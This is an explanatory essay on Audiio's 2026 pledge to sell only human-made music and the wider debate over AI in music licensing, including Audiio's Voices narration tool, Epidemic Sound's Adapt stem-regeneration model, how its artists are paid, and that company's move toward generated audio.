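# Audiio's rejection of AI-generated music, and the dispute over AI in music licensing

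## What Audiio announced, and how music licensing for video works

Audiio, a music licensing platform in Nashville, Tennessee, sells filmmakers, advertisers and people who post videos online permission to use recorded songs in their work. On 30 March 2026, its founder and chief executive, Joshua Read, emailed customers a letter about AI-generated music, addressed to filmmakers, musicians, advertising agencies and production companies. He wrote that all music on Audiio "is, and will remain, Human Made". He also wrote that the company is using AI detection software, which estimates from a track's audio how likely it is that a machine generated it, to help ensure that people made every track in the catalogue.

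PetaPixel's report from the same day, *Audiio Loudly Rejects AI-Generated Music in Lieu of ‘Human Made’*, put Read's position more strongly than he had. It paraphrased him as saying that generative AI has no place in the creation of music. Read himself wrote of "a line it cannot cross", which he went on to describe as a limit on what AI is able to do. It can imitate a style and speed up output, he wrote, but it cannot bring lived experience or emotional truth to a project. This is a judgement about quality, and someone who holds it might revise it if AI improved. The words "will remain" are a stronger statement, because they commit the company regardless of what AI can do later.

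PetaPixel discloses that Audiio sponsors its YouTube channel, so the letter is a better source for the company's promises than PetaPixel's coverage. The letter is also more favorable to AI than the headline suggests. Read began by saying that the spread of AI through everyday creative work is potentially good, and wrote near the end that the policy "is not about rejecting technology".

### The two rights in a recorded song

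A recorded song carries two copyrights, one for the composition (the melody, harmony and words) and one for the recording of a particular performance. Songwriters initially own the composition copyright, and a music publisher often handles it for them. Apple's *Marketing and Promotion*, a guide for musicians, describes publishers as the firms that register copyrights and manage the collection of revenue. The performer or a record label usually owns the recording copyright. If a band records a new version of an old song, the band owns its recording and the original writers still own the song, so a director who wants the band's version on a soundtrack needs permission from both.

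A sync (short for synchronisation) licence is permission to combine a musical composition with film or video. Using a particular recording of it also requires a master licence, though people in the trade often use "sync" for both. Getting both for a well-known song can be slow, because several writers may have contributed, each with a different publisher, and any one of them can refuse or hold out for more money. Unlike a studio, a wedding videographer with a film due in a few days can't afford to hire someone to negotiate these licences.

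Music libraries serve the second kind of customer. A library agrees terms with rights holders in advance, puts their tracks in a searchable catalogue and sells a standard licence, often by subscription. The subscriber gets permission to use the music but does not own it. Under a typical contract from another library, NeoSounds, the licence is worldwide but non-exclusive, so other customers can use the same track. The customer cannot transfer the licence, but may "synchronize Recordings into Content" and make the technical edits this requires. The contract also has separate definitions for work that a subscriber makes for a client, since a freelancer's video normally appears on someone else's channel. *Audiio Music Platform Review*, published by the competitor Legis Music, likewise describes Audiio's licence as non-exclusive and worldwide.

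Built In's *audiio*, a company profile on a jobs site, mentions customer projects ranging from charity fundraisers to global television campaigns. For the largest projects, the business looks more like traditional sync than a subscription. In traditional sync, a salesperson pitches individual songs to music supervisors, who choose and clear music for films and adverts. Audiio (2025) announced in July of that year that it had hired Brett Byrd to lead this work. He had previously placed songs with Netflix, Apple, Nike and Amazon Studios for the music distributor CD Baby.

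Customers who have paid for a licence can still receive a copyright claim when they put a video online. YouTube's Content ID system matches uploaded videos against registered recordings and lets whoever registered a recording claim the video. Audiio registers its own artists' songs with such systems. Audiio's *What is Content ID?* tells customers that a claim only acknowledges the artist, and that it is not a strike against their account and will not take the video down. The page also says that creators can use about 99% of the catalogue in videos that earn advertising money, and acknowledges that mistaken claims occasionally happen. In early 2023 the company was preparing a tracking system named SafeSync to protect customers from them, according to Lin in *Audiio.com Unveils Its Upcoming Mobile App and New Features*. Customers therefore pay partly for the music and partly to avoid trouble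 over using it. Read appealed to both concerns in March 2026 when he told customers that the music behind their work would be "original and safe".

### What a generative music model does

A generative music model is an AI system that produces new audio, usually from a written description, after training on existing recordings. One example is Google's Lyria 3. Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), a short technical summary from its developers, describes the method as latent diffusion and the training data as audio with text captions at different levels of detail. In a latent diffusion system, one network compresses each recording into a much shorter series of numbers, called latents, which keep most of what a listener would notice. The developers then add random noise to the latents and train a second network to remove it, using the caption as a guide. Over many examples, the second network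 learns which patterns of sound go with "slow piano" and which with "distorted guitar". To make a new track, the system starts from pure noise, and the same network removes the noise gradually, guided by the user's prompt. A decoder then turns the resulting latents into a sound wave. Image generators work in much the same way, as The Batch's *Gemini's Music Generator* points out.

A fully AI-generated track has no songwriter or performer, the two people whose permission a sync deal traditionally requires. Stewart (2026) writes in *How AI Music Works* that Suno and Udio, two services that sell generated songs to the public, can produce broadcast-quality tracks with vocals in under a minute.

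### The week before the letter

PetaPixel suggested that Read was responding to Google's Lyria 3 Pro, which it misspelled as "Lyra 3 Pro". Google announced the product on 25 March 2026, five days before the letter, in *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro* (2026). The basic Lyria 3 had arrived in the Gemini app a month earlier and made 30-second tracks. The Pro version makes tracks of up to three minutes, and users can ask for parts such as an intro, verse, chorus or bridge.

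Those two changes are directly relevant to music libraries. Thirty seconds of music is enough for a short advert or social media clip, but three minutes is the length of an ordinary song, and an editor who can specify where the chorus falls can plan a scene around it. Google also aimed the model at the people who subscribe to libraries. Google's *Lyria 3 Pro* presents the model as a tool for marketing videos, vlogs, podcasts and tutorials. The model is also available in Google Vids, the company's video-making app, where users can add a soundtrack without leaving the edit. Businesses can build it into their own music and video platforms.

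Still, the case that Google prompted the letter rests on timing and on PetaPixel's "appears to be". Read named no company or product. He mentioned "others in our space" who are moving toward AI-generated music, which fits competing libraries at least as well as it fits a search company, though he may have meant both. Five days was enough time to write the letter, but a policy that relies on detection software might well take longer to prepare, and Read didn't say in the letter when Audiio began using the software.

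The pressure has grown since. Google (2026) launched a successor, Lyria 3.5, on 29 July, with more complex melodies and more realistic vocals. It reached the Gemini app by early September, and Google's *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026) lists making a custom backing track for a video as one use.

### The company behind the promise

Audiio opened its online platform in January 2020. 4K Shooters' *Audiio Launches a Lifetime Music Licensing Membership* gives the opening roster as more than 250 independent artists and composers, and quotes two co-founders, Clay Jones, a former Universal Music Group artist, and Bodie Leonard, who looked after the technology. Built In dates the company's founding to 2018, which is compatible with the later launch because the company built a catalogue and supplied music to advertisers before the platform was ready. Accounts differ on who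 founded it. Built In credits Jones "and industry friends", Lin also credits Jones and friends, and none of these accounts mentions Read. However, Houstons' 2023 report, *Audiio Launches ‘Originals’*, names Read as founder and chief executive, and he signed the March letter with both titles, so he may have been one of the friends.

From the start the company sold single licences, an annual subscription and a lifetime membership, which let customers pay once and download music for the rest of their careers. The words "will remain" matter especially to lifetime members, because they have already paid for music that the company has yet to add to its catalogue.

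Most information about Audiio's size comes from its own statements, which don't all measure the same thing. Lin reported more than 1.5 million downloads and customers in over 100 countries by early 2023. In the July 2025 press release, Audiio said its music had been used in over 3 million projects across more than 150 countries. Read wrote in the March 2026 letter that the community had more than 100,000 filmmakers and 1,000 independent musicians, but didn't specify how many of the filmmakers were paying subscribers. Built In lists 16 employees.

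Read also wrote that Audiio adds more new artists and composers every month than most of its competitors add in a year, but he gave no number. Audiio had a roster of 250 in January 2020 and 1,000 musicians in March 2026. If those figures are comparable, its net growth averaged about ten a month, which is modest for such a large claim. Some artists will have left, though, and the recent pace could be much faster than the average.

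Audiio recruits its musicians and selects their songs rather than letting anyone upload. No Film School's *Meet Audiio, the Music Licensing Company Raising the Bar for Creators*, a post that Audiio paid for, put the early catalogue at over 3,000 songs, with 50 to 100 added each week. A few people could listen to every song at that rate. For such a company, a flood of machine-made uploads is a smaller risk than a trusted musician submitting a generated track as his or her own work. Audiio's staff might notice a change from that musician's earlier songs, or they might not think to check.

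### The AI that Audiio does sell

Read is right that Audiio uses technology constantly. PetaPixel's *Audiio’s New Elements 2.0 Promises Significantly Better Quality Stems* (2025) describes three AI tools on the platform. Customers can search Audiio's catalogue by pasting a link to a song on YouTube, Spotify or Apple Music into LinkMatch, or by entering a search in ordinary language into Hans AI. Elements 2.0 separates a finished recording into stems, the individual parts such as voice, drums and bass, so that an editor can drop the singing under a line of dialogue. The separation technology comes from AudioShake, and Audiio claims it is up to 300% more accurate than the version it replaced. None of the three tools composes music, but Elements shows that Audiio does not object to using AI to process a human recording after the artist has delivered it.

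A fourth tool comes much closer to the line. In December 2025, less than four months before the letter, Audiio launched Voices, which converts a customer's reading of a script into a professional's voice, such as that of an American woman named Angela. It launched with more than 24 voice styles, all built from real voice actors. PetaPixel's *Audiio ‘Voices’ Can Transform Your Voiceovers Into 24 Distinct Styles* reports that Audiio advises customers to record with the energy and accent they want in the result, because the model does not add a performance of its own. Audiio compares the tool to a voice mask, in contrast to text-to-speech systems, which need no speaker. Speech Technology's *Audiio Introduces Voices* reports that the company planned to add new voices and languages every month.

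The output is still synthetic audio, since the actor whose voice it carries never spoke those words. Audiio therefore rejects generated music but not all generative AI. Judging by Voices, it seems to accept the technology when a person supplies the performance and the people whose voices went into the model agreed to it. PetaPixel reported in March that Audiio worked with human artists on the tool and compensated them. PetaPixel drew the same comparison with Epidemic Sound, a rival library whose music policy has since diverged from Audiio's.

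It is less clear how much voice actors gain from the arrangement. Audiio told PetaPixel that Voices is not meant to replace them and would mainly be used before casting, in rough cuts and pitches, to give clients a rough idea of the narration. But the company also recommended it to individual creators who have no access to voice actors, and in the launch announcement Read promoted it as professional narration "without hiring costs, scheduling delays, or language barriers". A YouTuber who publishes a video with a converted voice will not cast an actor for it afterwards. Much of what Read wrote in March about the human source of feeling in a song would also apply to narration, though Audiio would presumably answer that a person still speaks the words that Voices converts.

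That answer raises an awkward case for music. Suppose a songwriter with a weak voice sings a demo, and a similar tool converts it into the voice of a fine singer who has consented and been paid. A person wrote and performed the song, but a model generated the sound that the audience hears. Audiio already sells the spoken equivalent, but it is unclear from the letter whether it would accept the song.

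### What Read left out

Read never defined "Human Made". He wrote only of tracks "crafted by human hands", which excludes a track that someone generated from a prompt and downloaded. It is unclear whether the phrase also excludes AI-assisted tracks, where a musician does most of the work and uses AI to mix, separate instruments or suggest a chord. Read welcomes AI in the creative workflow in his opening lines, so a musician could reasonably take the letter as permission for all of these uses.

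Read also did not name the detector or say how often it misses generated tracks or wrongly flags human-made ones. He did not explain whether the software judges by sound alone or also looks for hidden marks, such as the inaudible watermark that Google embeds in everything Lyria produces. It is also unclear whether Audiio has run the software on its whole back catalogue or only on new submissions. The phrase "help ensure" leaves room for a human listener to make the final decision, but Read's letter does not describe one.

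The letter's most serious omission for the 1,000 musicians is an appeals process. A songwriter could lose income and reputation if the detector flags a real recording, and the letter gives no way to contest the result, such as submitting project files or early drafts. A smaller omission affects customers. The letter doesn't promise that Audiio will tell an agency if it later discovers that a track the agency bought and used in a finished advert was AI-generated.

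An artist agreement could fill most of these gaps by having musicians warrant how they made their work, and a customer licence could fill the rest. No such terms from Audiio have been found, nor has a later statement clarifying the letter. It is unconfirmed whether the policy still stood in late 2026.

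## The case for selling only music made by people

Read's letter contains only a few sentences of argument, but other companies that refuse fully AI-generated tracks have explained their reasons in more detail. Together they make five arguments. Some are moral, and would hold even if generated music were as good as anything a person could write. Others are empirical and depend on how good the music is, what the law allows or what customers want, so even if they are right in 2026, they could be wrong a few years later.

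### Lived experience

Bridge.audio, which also serves the sync market, shares Read's main argument, that a model has no lived experience to draw on. Cramer, in *Human First*, the company's position on AI, writes that music moves people because it reflects "lived experience, culture, vulnerability, and intention". On this view, a songwriter who has lost a parent can choose the line that is true to the loss, while a model produces lines typical of songs about grief, so its song would be competent but generic. This is an empirical claim about how the music sounds, and it is wrong if audiences respond just as strongly to generated songs.

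Bandcamp, an online store where fans buy music directly from artists, makes a version of this case that doesn't depend on how the music sounds. On 13 January 2026 it banned music that AI generates wholly or in substantial part. In a statement quoted in *Musicians are more than mere producers of sound* (Simpson, 2026), it called music "much more than a product to be consumed" and traced it to a human dialogue older than writing. Bandcamp's general manager, Dan Melnick, argued that the process matters as well as the result. *AI-Generated Music* (CMS, 2026), a law firm's commentary on the ban, reports that he compared people who type a prompt and then claim to be musicians to people who drive 26.2 miles and claim to have run a marathon. The comparison works because a car already covers the distance faster than any runner, and improving the car wouldn't make its driver a marathon runner.

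However, Melnick's argument suits Bandcamp better than Audiio. A fan on Bandcamp is paying a particular musician and may well care how she made the record. A filmmaker who needs forty seconds of piano under an interview is mostly buying a result, and the audience will probably never learn the pianist's name. Some filmmakers care about process for its own sake, but Read needs the claim about results to persuade the rest, and that claim could become false as models improve.

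Holly Herndon, an experimental musician with a Stanford doctorate who made an album with her own AI system, also objects to the process argument. In a reply to the ban quoted by Stereogum (2026), she claimed to have "more authorship in my models" than most pop stars have in their songs. A musician who spends years building and training a model has done the kind of work that Melnick values. His comparison therefore counts against someone who types a prompt, but not against everyone whose final audio comes from a model.

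### A catalogue that buyers can trust

Read also promised customers that they could "license with confidence". Several competitors make similar promises. Musicbed tells customers that its direct relationships with artists mean "you always know exactly where your music comes from". Artyfile allows no AI-generated music and says that professional musicians compose and perform every track, in studios that include Abbey Road. Steam Music, a sync agency, argues in its *AI Policy Statement* that doubts about who owns generated music conflict with its promise to offer clients legally sound opportunities.

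The best reason to trust a catalogue of music made only by people is that someone can answer for each track. A named musician can explain where a melody came from, produce early drafts and sign a warranty, while someone who typed a prompt may honestly not know where the model got the tune.

But a human-made track is not necessarily original. People also copy, sometimes without noticing, and songwriters sued each other for plagiarism long before generative models existed. A "human-made" label helps a buyer only if the library also checks what its musicians submit, and how much it helps depends on copyright law.

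### Consent and displacement

The *AI Policy* of Subvert, a cooperative music platform, contains one of the fullest statements of the case from musicians' rights. Between May 2025 and March 2026, 68 members contributed 352 posts to the discussion behind the policy. They object that the dominant generative systems were trained on millions of artists' work without consent and now threaten to devalue those artists' labour. The claim about consent is well supported. *Guilt-free AI?* (McEvoy, 2026) reports that Suno has admitted scraping huge quantities of music from the internet, much of it copyrighted, and training its early models on it without asking the owners.

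The two complaints are much stronger together. Job loss alone is a weak reason to reject a technology. Drum machines took work from some session drummers, and hardly anyone thinks a music library should reject tracks that use them. But the musicians who lose work to generative models also made the music used to train them, and nobody asked their permission or paid them. This is a moral argument, and it gets stronger as generated music improves, because more musicians stand to lose work.

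Developers can fix the consent problem, which weakens the case for selling only music made by people. McEvoy's article features Moises Studio, which offers musicians AI tools trained on licensed data. Unchained Music's *Statement on AI Music* directs the distributor's artists to models certified by Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that checks whether developers used copyrighted work without a licence. If certified models become good enough to replace musicians, the only remaining objection will be that they displace people.

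Read told musicians "we are standing with you" but did not mention training data. EmuBands, which distributes independent artists' recordings to streaming services and refuses music that is wholly or predominantly AI-generated, does not mention it either. Under the heading "Supporting artists, not replacing them", the company says it exists to help people who write songs, perform live and build careers. If Audiio and EmuBands had objected to training without consent, they would have faced the awkward question of what to do about a model whose developer had asked permission and paid for the training data.

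### Scarcity

Cynthia Zhu, co-founder of the AI music company HeartMuLa, thinks the market is beginning to put a price on authorship. Her Hypebot article *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) points to independent artists and labels who advertise their music as "Human-First" and are reportedly gaining ground. The reasoning is that once anyone can make adequate background music for almost nothing, customers will pay only for what a model can't supply, such as the knowledge that a person wrote the song. Melnick made a related point in MusicRadar's *Bandcamp is not built to break you as an artist*, calling his company's business model "very well positioned for the age of AI" because it already depends on relationships between fans and artists. Read only hinted at this argument when he wrote that Audiio's mission "feels even more important now".

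This is a prediction about demand, and ordinary economics gives at least as much reason to expect the opposite. A cheap substitute usually lowers the price of the original unless enough buyers care about the difference. A little evidence suggests that some do. SubmitHub, where musicians pay to put songs in front of curators, found that curators approved 16% of submissions that its detector rated at least 85% likely to be AI, compared with 31% for non-AI music. Curators can opt out of receiving AI music, so outright opponents probably account for little of the gap. But people who submit generated tracks may be less skilled on average, and curators looking for songs to promote want different things from video editors.

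Zhu herself identifies a more serious problem, which is that musicians have more reason to claim the label falsely as it becomes more profitable. The label therefore becomes "more valuable and less trustworthy on the same schedule". Anyone can type "Human-First" on a web page, whereas organic food has paid inspectors.

The promise to sell only human-made music is also less rare than the companies making it suggest. Artyfile describes its ban as going against almost every trend in the industry, and RouteNote's *AI Music and the video creator* says almost every major licensing platform seems to have become an AI company. But Soundstripe says real artists compose, perform and produce every track in its library, and Musicbed, Bridge.audio and Steam Music advertise real artists too. Filmmakers who want human-made music have several companies to choose from, so the promise alone probably won't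 let Audiio charge more than its competitors.

### The flood of generated tracks

The best figures on the volume of AI-generated music come from TIDAL, a streaming service. On 24 November 2026 it announced that it would ban fully AI-generated tracks from 9 December. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reports that such tracks made up 43% of everything delivered to the service in the previous 90 days, and more than 60% on 6 November. *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) reports that about 27 million were already in the catalogue and that 96% of these had no plays in three months. TIDAL's head, Robert Andersen, said that musicians should not find their work "buried under tracks no one asked for". The service had earlier tried labelling generated tracks and withholding royalties from them, but they kept arriving.

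EmuBands also worries about discovery, and fears that generated tracks will dilute royalty pools, the money that streaming services divide largely according to plays. TIDAL's figures support the concern about discovery better than the one about royalties, because a track that nobody plays takes nothing from the pool. Still, somebody did play about a million of the tracks (4% of 27 million). MusicHub, another distributor, complains that its staff cannot evaluate submissions at this scale.

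Large numbers of generated tracks would make a music library slower to search. An editor looking for a warm acoustic guitar track would rather have twenty good options than twenty thousand of unknown quality. Steam Music says it already receives more excellent human-made music than it can accept. If the same is true of other libraries, their customers lose little when the libraries refuse generated tracks.

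But this is mainly an argument for curation. A library that picks its songs by hand could accept five outstanding generated tracks and turn down the rest. Herndon called the problem spam, and suggested flagging accounts that post an inhuman amount of music. The best answer to her is that refusing all generated music takes less work than listening to it all, provided the library can recognise it. That answer is stronger for TIDAL and the distributors, which receive music in bulk, than for Audiio, which recruits its musicians. It would also weaken if software became good at finding the few generated tracks worth hearing.

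### The objection from self-interest

PetaPixel observed in March that generated music clearly threatens the core business of licensing platforms, and suggested that this was a major reason for Audiio's opposition. It very likely was, because a customer who can generate a soundtrack inside a video editor has less reason to keep paying for a music library.

Even so, the motive doesn't refute any of the five arguments. People often defend true claims because they profit from them, and anyone can look into whether Suno took recordings without permission without having to trust Read. A threat to the business also doesn't make refusal inevitable, since a worried library can start selling generated music itself.

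The motive matters when a company asks customers to take its word. Read's customers cannot inspect the detector, and few have compared human-made and generated tracks across many projects, so they rely on his judgement and honesty when he says that the catalogue is safe and that AI cannot supply emotional truth. He would have had the same commercial reason to make these claims if they were false, so his making them is weak evidence that they are true. The same applies to Artyfile's assurance that an inability to compete was not its reason for banning AI music, and to Google's praise for its own model.

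A refusal is better evidence of sincerity when it costs money. Hypebot's *SubmitHub Will Give Up 10% of Its Revenue* (2026) reports that SubmitHub decided in September to bar tracks that reach its 85% threshold from its core promotion services, which would cost it about a tenth of its revenue. It acted partly out of conviction, and the developer of its detector wrote that making real music isn't easy, "but that's kind of the point". SubmitHub also had a business reason. Spotify had just decided to leave artists it labels as "AI Personas" out of its recommendations by default, and SubmitHub did not want to sell promotion that was unlikely to work. It still sells Meta advertising to people with AI tracks. Read did not estimate what Audiio's refusal costs, and even a costly refusal would show only that he believes what he wrote.

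### The objection from Audiio's voice tool

Audiio also faces a charge of inconsistency because it refuses AI music but sells Voices, an AI narration tool. Audiio can reply that voice artists took part and that it paid them, as PetaPixel reported. Its launch announcement did not mention payment. Epidemic Sound has published payment terms for its equivalent tool. Each artist receives a fixed fee for the session that trains the model, then a share of an annual bonus pool that depends on how popular the voice is.

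Audiio could offer its 1,000 musicians terms as good as those of Voices. Those who agreed would record material for a generative music model, collect a fee and share in a yearly pool, and Audiio would sell the tracks the model produced. If consent and payment are enough to justify Voices, they are enough to justify this model too. But Read's promise rules it out, so his refusal must rest on something more than consent and payment.

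Other companies treat consent and human authorship as separate tests. Unchained Music requires its artists to use AI tools built on ethically sourced data, and still rejects tracks that AI made substantially or entirely. Subvert allows a cloned voice if its owner has given documented consent, but prohibits "without exception" songs generated entirely from a prompt. 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won't Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music* reports that TIDAL acknowledged a debate about tracks from "fairly and properly licensed models" when it stopped paying royalties on AI-generated music. Neither Giella nor Houghton reports any exemption for such tracks in the November ban.

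If Audiio rejects AI music because it takes work from composers, it would have to condemn Voices too. A narrator who never joined Voices can lose a job to it, just as a composer outside the paid group could lose one to the music model. A company selling a music generator could also defend it as Audiio defends Voices, since editors use temporary music in rough cuts too and many hobbyists cannot afford a composer.

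Authorship is a better candidate. Subvert defines human-made work as work in which a person "originated the creative content". A customer who uses Voices reads the script and decides on the pace and emphasis, and the model changes whose voice the audience hears, whereas when a customer types a prompt for music, the model generates the melody, harmony and performance. Audiio could therefore sell Voices and refuse generated music under the rule that a person must supply the performance. But that rule would not protect professional narrators, so Audiio could not adopt it and still present the refusal as a defence of creative jobs.

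## The case for using AI to alter human recordings: Epidemic Sound

Epidemic Sound, a music licensing platform founded in Stockholm in 2009, lets customers use AI to replace the drums, the bass or more on one of its tracks, provided that the track began with a human artist and that the artist gets paid. The company launched Adapt, the tool that does this, in September 2025. The launch announcement quoted Oscar Höglund, its chief executive at the time, as saying that many companies were racing to "flood the market with AI-generated tracks", while his own would use AI to enhance human creativity, not replace it (Epidemic Sound, 2025).

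The practical argument is that altering a track lets its artist keep a sale that might otherwise be lost. A filmmaker might find a track that suits her scene but runs twenty seconds too long and has drums that compete with the dialogue. Without a way to alter it using AI, she can cut it by hand, look for another track, or generate one that fits. If she generates one, no artist in the library earns anything. Steve Wright, a filmmaker with 1.6 million subscribers, praised Adapt on these grounds in the announcement, though he belongs to the company's Creator Council and isn't an independent reviewer.

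### The three commitments

The fullest statement of the position is Epidemic Sound's *Our commitments to artists and content creators in the AI paradigm*. The first commitment is that human creativity "will always transcend technology", and the company promises that it will always invest in music from human artists. The second is that AI music must give artists another source of income. The third is that AI tools must meet genuine user needs, by which the company means better search and tools for adapting tracks.

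None of these is a ban on generated music. The first comes closest, because it adds that technology can never replace human creativity, but a company can keep investing in human artists while also selling generated tracks. The second sets a condition that AI music has to meet, which suggests that the company hasn't ruled such music out.

PetaPixel quoted this document in March 2026 to show that Epidemic Sound shared Audiio's stance. It quoted the explanatory text under the second commitment, about "music made by real artists", but left out the heading, about AI music as a source of income. Its readers therefore had little reason to suspect that the two companies might differ.

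The commitments are undated. The current text mentions Adapt's payment pool and the artist bonus for 2026, both announced on 17 September 2025, so this version dates from that day or later. In that day's announcement, Höglund used nearly the same words as the second commitment. By December 2025, Epidemic Sound was referring to "our AI commitments" on the page for its experimental tools. The company therefore most likely issued the commitments in the autumn of 2025, which fits PetaPixel's "late last year", although it may have revised an earlier text.

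### What a customer can change

According to Epidemic Sound's *How to use Adapt*, subscribers pick a track from the catalogue and see it divided into segments such as intro, verse and chorus, which they can delete or reorder. They can also set the length to 15, 30 or 60 seconds, or to any length up to five minutes.

To change the sound, she selects one or more stems (melody, instruments, bass and drums) and describes what she wants to hear. The company advises describing the desired result, such as "Strings, dreamy, hopeful, chill", rather than the change. Adapt then creates new stems to match. She can compare each one with the original, keep whichever she prefers, and download the finished mix or the separate stems. Each change of sound uses credits from a monthly allowance, but changes of length are free.

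Customers can't upload music from elsewhere or replace the melody of a track that has vocals. Every adaptation starts again from the original, so they can't gradually replace an entire track through repeated adaptations. The company warns that some users hear unwanted artifacts, and that results tend to be better when the request stays close to the original genre and mood.

### How the model makes a new part

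*When music generation models get mixed signals*, a post by Epidemic Sound's engineers, explains the technology behind Adapt. It was published on 28 April 2026, according to *AI research*, the company's index of technical posts. Adapt runs on a latent diffusion model, as Google's Lyria 3 does, and was trained with a method called rectified flow.

Let x₀ be a real recording in compressed form and ε a sample of random noise. During training, the engineers mix the two in varying proportions:

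x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

The mixture is pure music at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The direction from music to noise is v = ε − x₀, which is the same at every point on the line between them. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and some guidance, and learns to predict v. To make new audio, the system starts from noise at t = 1 and moves against the predicted direction in small steps until it reaches t = 0. The engineers used eight steps in their tests.

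A text prompt and stems from an existing track guide the model. The prompt applies to the whole track, while the stems change from moment to moment, so they carry the track's rhythm and harmony. With both, the model produces a new part, such as drums, that fits the original song. Without the stems, it generates music from text alone, as Suno and Lyria do.

### Whether an adapted track is new music

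Epidemic Sound calls Adapt an editor on the tool's product page, *Adapt*, and contrasts it with generators that create music from scratch. The company says a customer can't use it to turn a rock song into a full orchestral piece, and that an adapted track keeps the original's core melody. Linn Westerberg, who runs music distribution at the company, said in Music AI's *Epidemic Sound Advances AI in Music with Open Collaboration and Fair Remuneration* that the team wanted Adapt to be an accompaniment to a track, not a way to generate a whole one.

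This is right for some uses of the tool. If a customer removes the second verse and mutes the singer, everything the audience hears is still a recording of the artist. But if she asks for new drums, the audience hears a drum part that nobody played. Adapt selects all of a track's stems by default. If she leaves that setting alone for an instrumental, she asks the model to replace every part, including the melody, and the file she downloads may contain none of the original recording. Some of the composition survives, such as the tempo, the chords and the order of sections, but it is hard to know how much of the tune does without listening to many examples.

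The engineers' experiment suggests that the prompt can make the music very different from its source. They took 51 instrumental tracks in seven genres and wrote a prompt for each based on its genre, mood and style. They generated music from each prompt in three ways: with stems from the matching track, with stems from a track in a different genre, and with no stems. They scored the results with CLAP, a separate model that measures how well audio matches a description. Scores above 0.4 count as good.

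The median was 0.46 with matching stems, 0.44 with text alone and 0.42 with stems from the wrong genre. The gap between matching stems and text alone was not statistically significant. The output therefore mostly followed the prompt, even when the source track conflicted with it. The human recording may still improve the composition or sound quality, which CLAP does not measure. The engineers did not report a listening test.

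Changing the instruments generates new music, in that the sound and performance are new, though the composition usually isn't wholly new. "Editor" fairly describes the customer's role, but the model is still generating music. Epidemic Sound's customer guide, *What is AI music?*, says the company "doesn't currently use generative AI to create music". That is hard to accept, because it is true only if creating music means starting from nothing.

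### Training and the artist's opt-out

Epidemic Sound's guide for advertisers, *Can brands use AI music safely?*, states that the company trained Adapt only on data it fully owns or has licensed. That sets Adapt apart from Suno's early models, but it doesn't quite settle whether the musicians agreed. Epidemic Sound buys its tracks outright, and Herlitz, its chief technology officer at the time, wrote in *How purpose and capability build true AI innovation* that because the company owns all the rights, it can train models on the entire catalogue. The rights holder that consented is therefore Epidemic Sound itself. A composer who sold the company a track in 2015 could hardly have expected it to be used to train a music generator ten years later.

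Artists have a say over adaptation. The launch announcement and the advertisers' guide both describe a right to opt out, while the engineers wrote that customers can adapt tracks whose artist "has opted in". An artist who never answers the company's emails would have her tracks included only under an opt-out system. Opt-out looks more likely, since it appears in both the announcement and the guide for paying customers. Neither description includes a way for artists to keep a track out of the training data.

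Westerberg said the company was "happily surprised" by how keen artists were once they saw the tool, and credited the trust it had built with them. Epidemic Sound also developed Adapt with selected artists. One of them, Ooyy, said in the announcement that the tool would help his music reach more people. But companies are unlikely to quote unhappy artists in a press release, and Epidemic Sound hasn't published what share of its artists opted out.

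### What the artists receive

Epidemic Sound pays artists a fixed upfront fee for each track and half of the royalties from streaming services. Artists can also earn from two annual bonus pools. The Soundtrack Bonus, which started at $1.5 million in 2021, is $4.2 million for 2026. The Adaptive Soundtrack Bonus, introduced with Adapt, is about $1 million and pays artists when customers download adapted versions of their tracks.

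The company promoted this as a 43% increase in bonuses. Roughly two-thirds of the extra money comes from the new pool for artists whose tracks customers adapt, while the general bonus rose by about 14%, from $3.7 million. A new pool of exactly $1 million would make the total increase about 41%, but Epidemic Sound describes the pool in its commitments as "over $1 million", which would account for the difference.

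The adaptation pool would come to roughly $18 a track, and the general bonus to $76, if each were divided evenly across the catalogue of about 55,000 tracks. Few tracks will earn those amounts, because payment depends on popularity. If, for illustration, the most popular 1% of tracks took half of the adaptation pool, each of those 550 tracks would earn about $900 and the rest would average about $9. At that average, an artist with thirty tracks outside the top group would make less than $300 a year from Adapt.

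A fixed pool also weakens the company's promise to advertisers that it pays artists every time someone downloads an adapted track. A $1 million pool pays a dollar per download if customers download a million adaptations in a year, but ten cents if they download ten million. Artists as a group gain nothing from the extra use unless the company enlarges the pool, which it may well do, as it has with the Soundtrack Bonus.

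The payments must also be weighed against the work that Adapt could replace. A library that needed a cheerful acoustic track and a sad one might once have commissioned them from two composers. Now a customer can turn the cheerful track into a sad one. The first composer receives a small bonus, and the second may never get the commission. Epidemic Sound's case is strongest if its customers would otherwise have used an AI music generator, since both composers would then have lost the sale anyway, and weaker if they would have licensed another human-made track.

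### The move toward generated audio

Epidemic Sound had begun to reorganise around AI while Höglund was still in charge. In November 2025 it nominated a co-founder, Hjalmar Winbladh, as chair to speed up its AI-driven growth, and three directors left the board. Höglund welcomed the change as a way to focus investment for "an AI-centric world".

Epidemic Sound then announced, in *Co-Founder Oscar Höglund steps down as CEO*, that he was moving to the board after 18 years and that Sara Börsvik, the chief financial officer, was taking over as interim chief executive "with immediate effect". Parsers VC, a site that collects company news, lists the announcement under 11 March 2026, but Börsvik's later biography in Epidemic Sound's *Management team* dates her interim period from January. She may have started before the company announced it, or the biography may be wrong.

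On 21 April, three weeks after Read's letter, Epidemic Sound (2026) announced a new strategy. Customers would be able to choose among human-made music, their own AI-altered versions of it and, "over time, fully generated audio". The company also planned AI video tools and a service for auditing brands' music licences, which it launched in June as Soundproof (Epidemic Sound, 2026).

The word "audio" most naturally refers to generated music here, because the new product comes last in a list that begins with human-created music and continues with adapted music. *Building the next chapter of creativity* follows the same order, though Börsvik's phrase there is "new forms of generated sound". Either phrase could also cover generated sound effects, such as footsteps and slamming doors, since Epidemic Sound sells about 250,000 sound effects as well as music.

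Börsvik also wrote that the company was proposing changes that would affect around 150 roles. According to a report in the Swedish newspaper Dagens industri, summarized in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Epidemic Sound News & Updates*, this was about a third of the workforce, and management said the cuts were not financially motivated. These are staff jobs, not places on the artist roster. In the April announcement, the company promised artists fair compensation but also a "more demand-driven model aligned with customer needs". It didn't explain the phrase, which could mean commissioning more of what customers search for or buying fewer tracks.

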